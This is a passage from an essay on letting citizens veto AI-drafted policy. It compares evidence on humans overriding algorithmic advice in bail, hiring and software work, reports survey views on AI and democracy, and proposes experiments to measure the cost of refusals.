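Bail decisions are unusually easy to assess because the law in that city told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and court records showed whether it occurred. The researchers say that sentencing and college admissions would be much harder to assess, because decision-makers may pursue several aims at once. Policy is more like sentencing. A citizen who votes against a congestion charge may give more weight to the cost to commuters than the drafter did, and it would be wrong to count her vote as a mistake. Applying the 90% figure for judges to voters would probably exaggerate how many of their refusals are errors.

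Having many people vote on each decision would remove some of the judges' mistakes. If a hundred judges voted on each defendant, it would hardly matter that one of them had heard an upsetting case the day before. But a notorious crime by a released prisoner can upset many voters at once, because they all see it in the news.

The judges who beat the algorithm had useful information that it lacked. Citizens also know things that a drafter may lack, such as whether the last bus leaves before the hospital's late shift ends. Their refusals are likely to be most useful on proposals where they have such knowledge, and least useful on something like bank capital rules, where few of them do. Hoffman and colleagues studied simple jobs, and think that a manager's private knowledge could be more useful where the work is complex.

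The method from the bail study could help measure the effects of a citizen veto. Suppose a government randomly assigned several hundred similar local proposals, such as traffic schemes, to citizens' panels. Some panels would approve nearly everything, and the results would show roughly how the schemes that stricter panels rejected would have turned out. Researchers could then estimate how often panels reject good schemes and catch harmful ones. People would first have to agree on a measure of success, which is easier for road accidents than for most government policies.

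### Whether better advice meets fewer refusals

If people refused less as advice improved, the outcome cost of a veto would shrink, but there is little evidence that they do. In the hiring study, the benefit of the test seemed to grow with time, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers needed practice to use it well. In the bail study, the city had given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s and had updated the algorithm several times, yet between 2016 and 2020 judges still refused more than half of its recommendations to detain. At the software company, the share of accepted changes stayed flat while three new generations of models came out, but that share also depends on what developers chose to submit, so it is a poor test.

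Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest, if anything, that people don't defer to an AI in proportion to its quality. If they did, human-AI combinations would lose little when the AI was better than the people, but they lost most in those cases. None of these studies keeps the same people on the same task while the advice improves, so they can't settle the question.

Some citizens also object to machine decisions however good they are. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy, 65.8% said an AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives do. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, while 49.7% wanted one that helped them understand the issues so they could decide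 themselves.

The sample was young, urban and online, and CIP does not present it as representative of any country. A citizen veto falls between the survey's options, because an AI would write the rules but people would have the last word. Some respondents who refuse to let an AI set the rules might accept that, and others might vote "No" to whatever it drafted. One of the most widely endorsed explanations was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, and improving the proposals would not address that objection.

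Researchers could show the same panels drafts by successive models without saying which model wrote each one, and have independent experts rate the drafts. If refusals fell only when panels learned that a newer model had written the draft, the panels would be responding to the model's reputation rather than the quality of its work.
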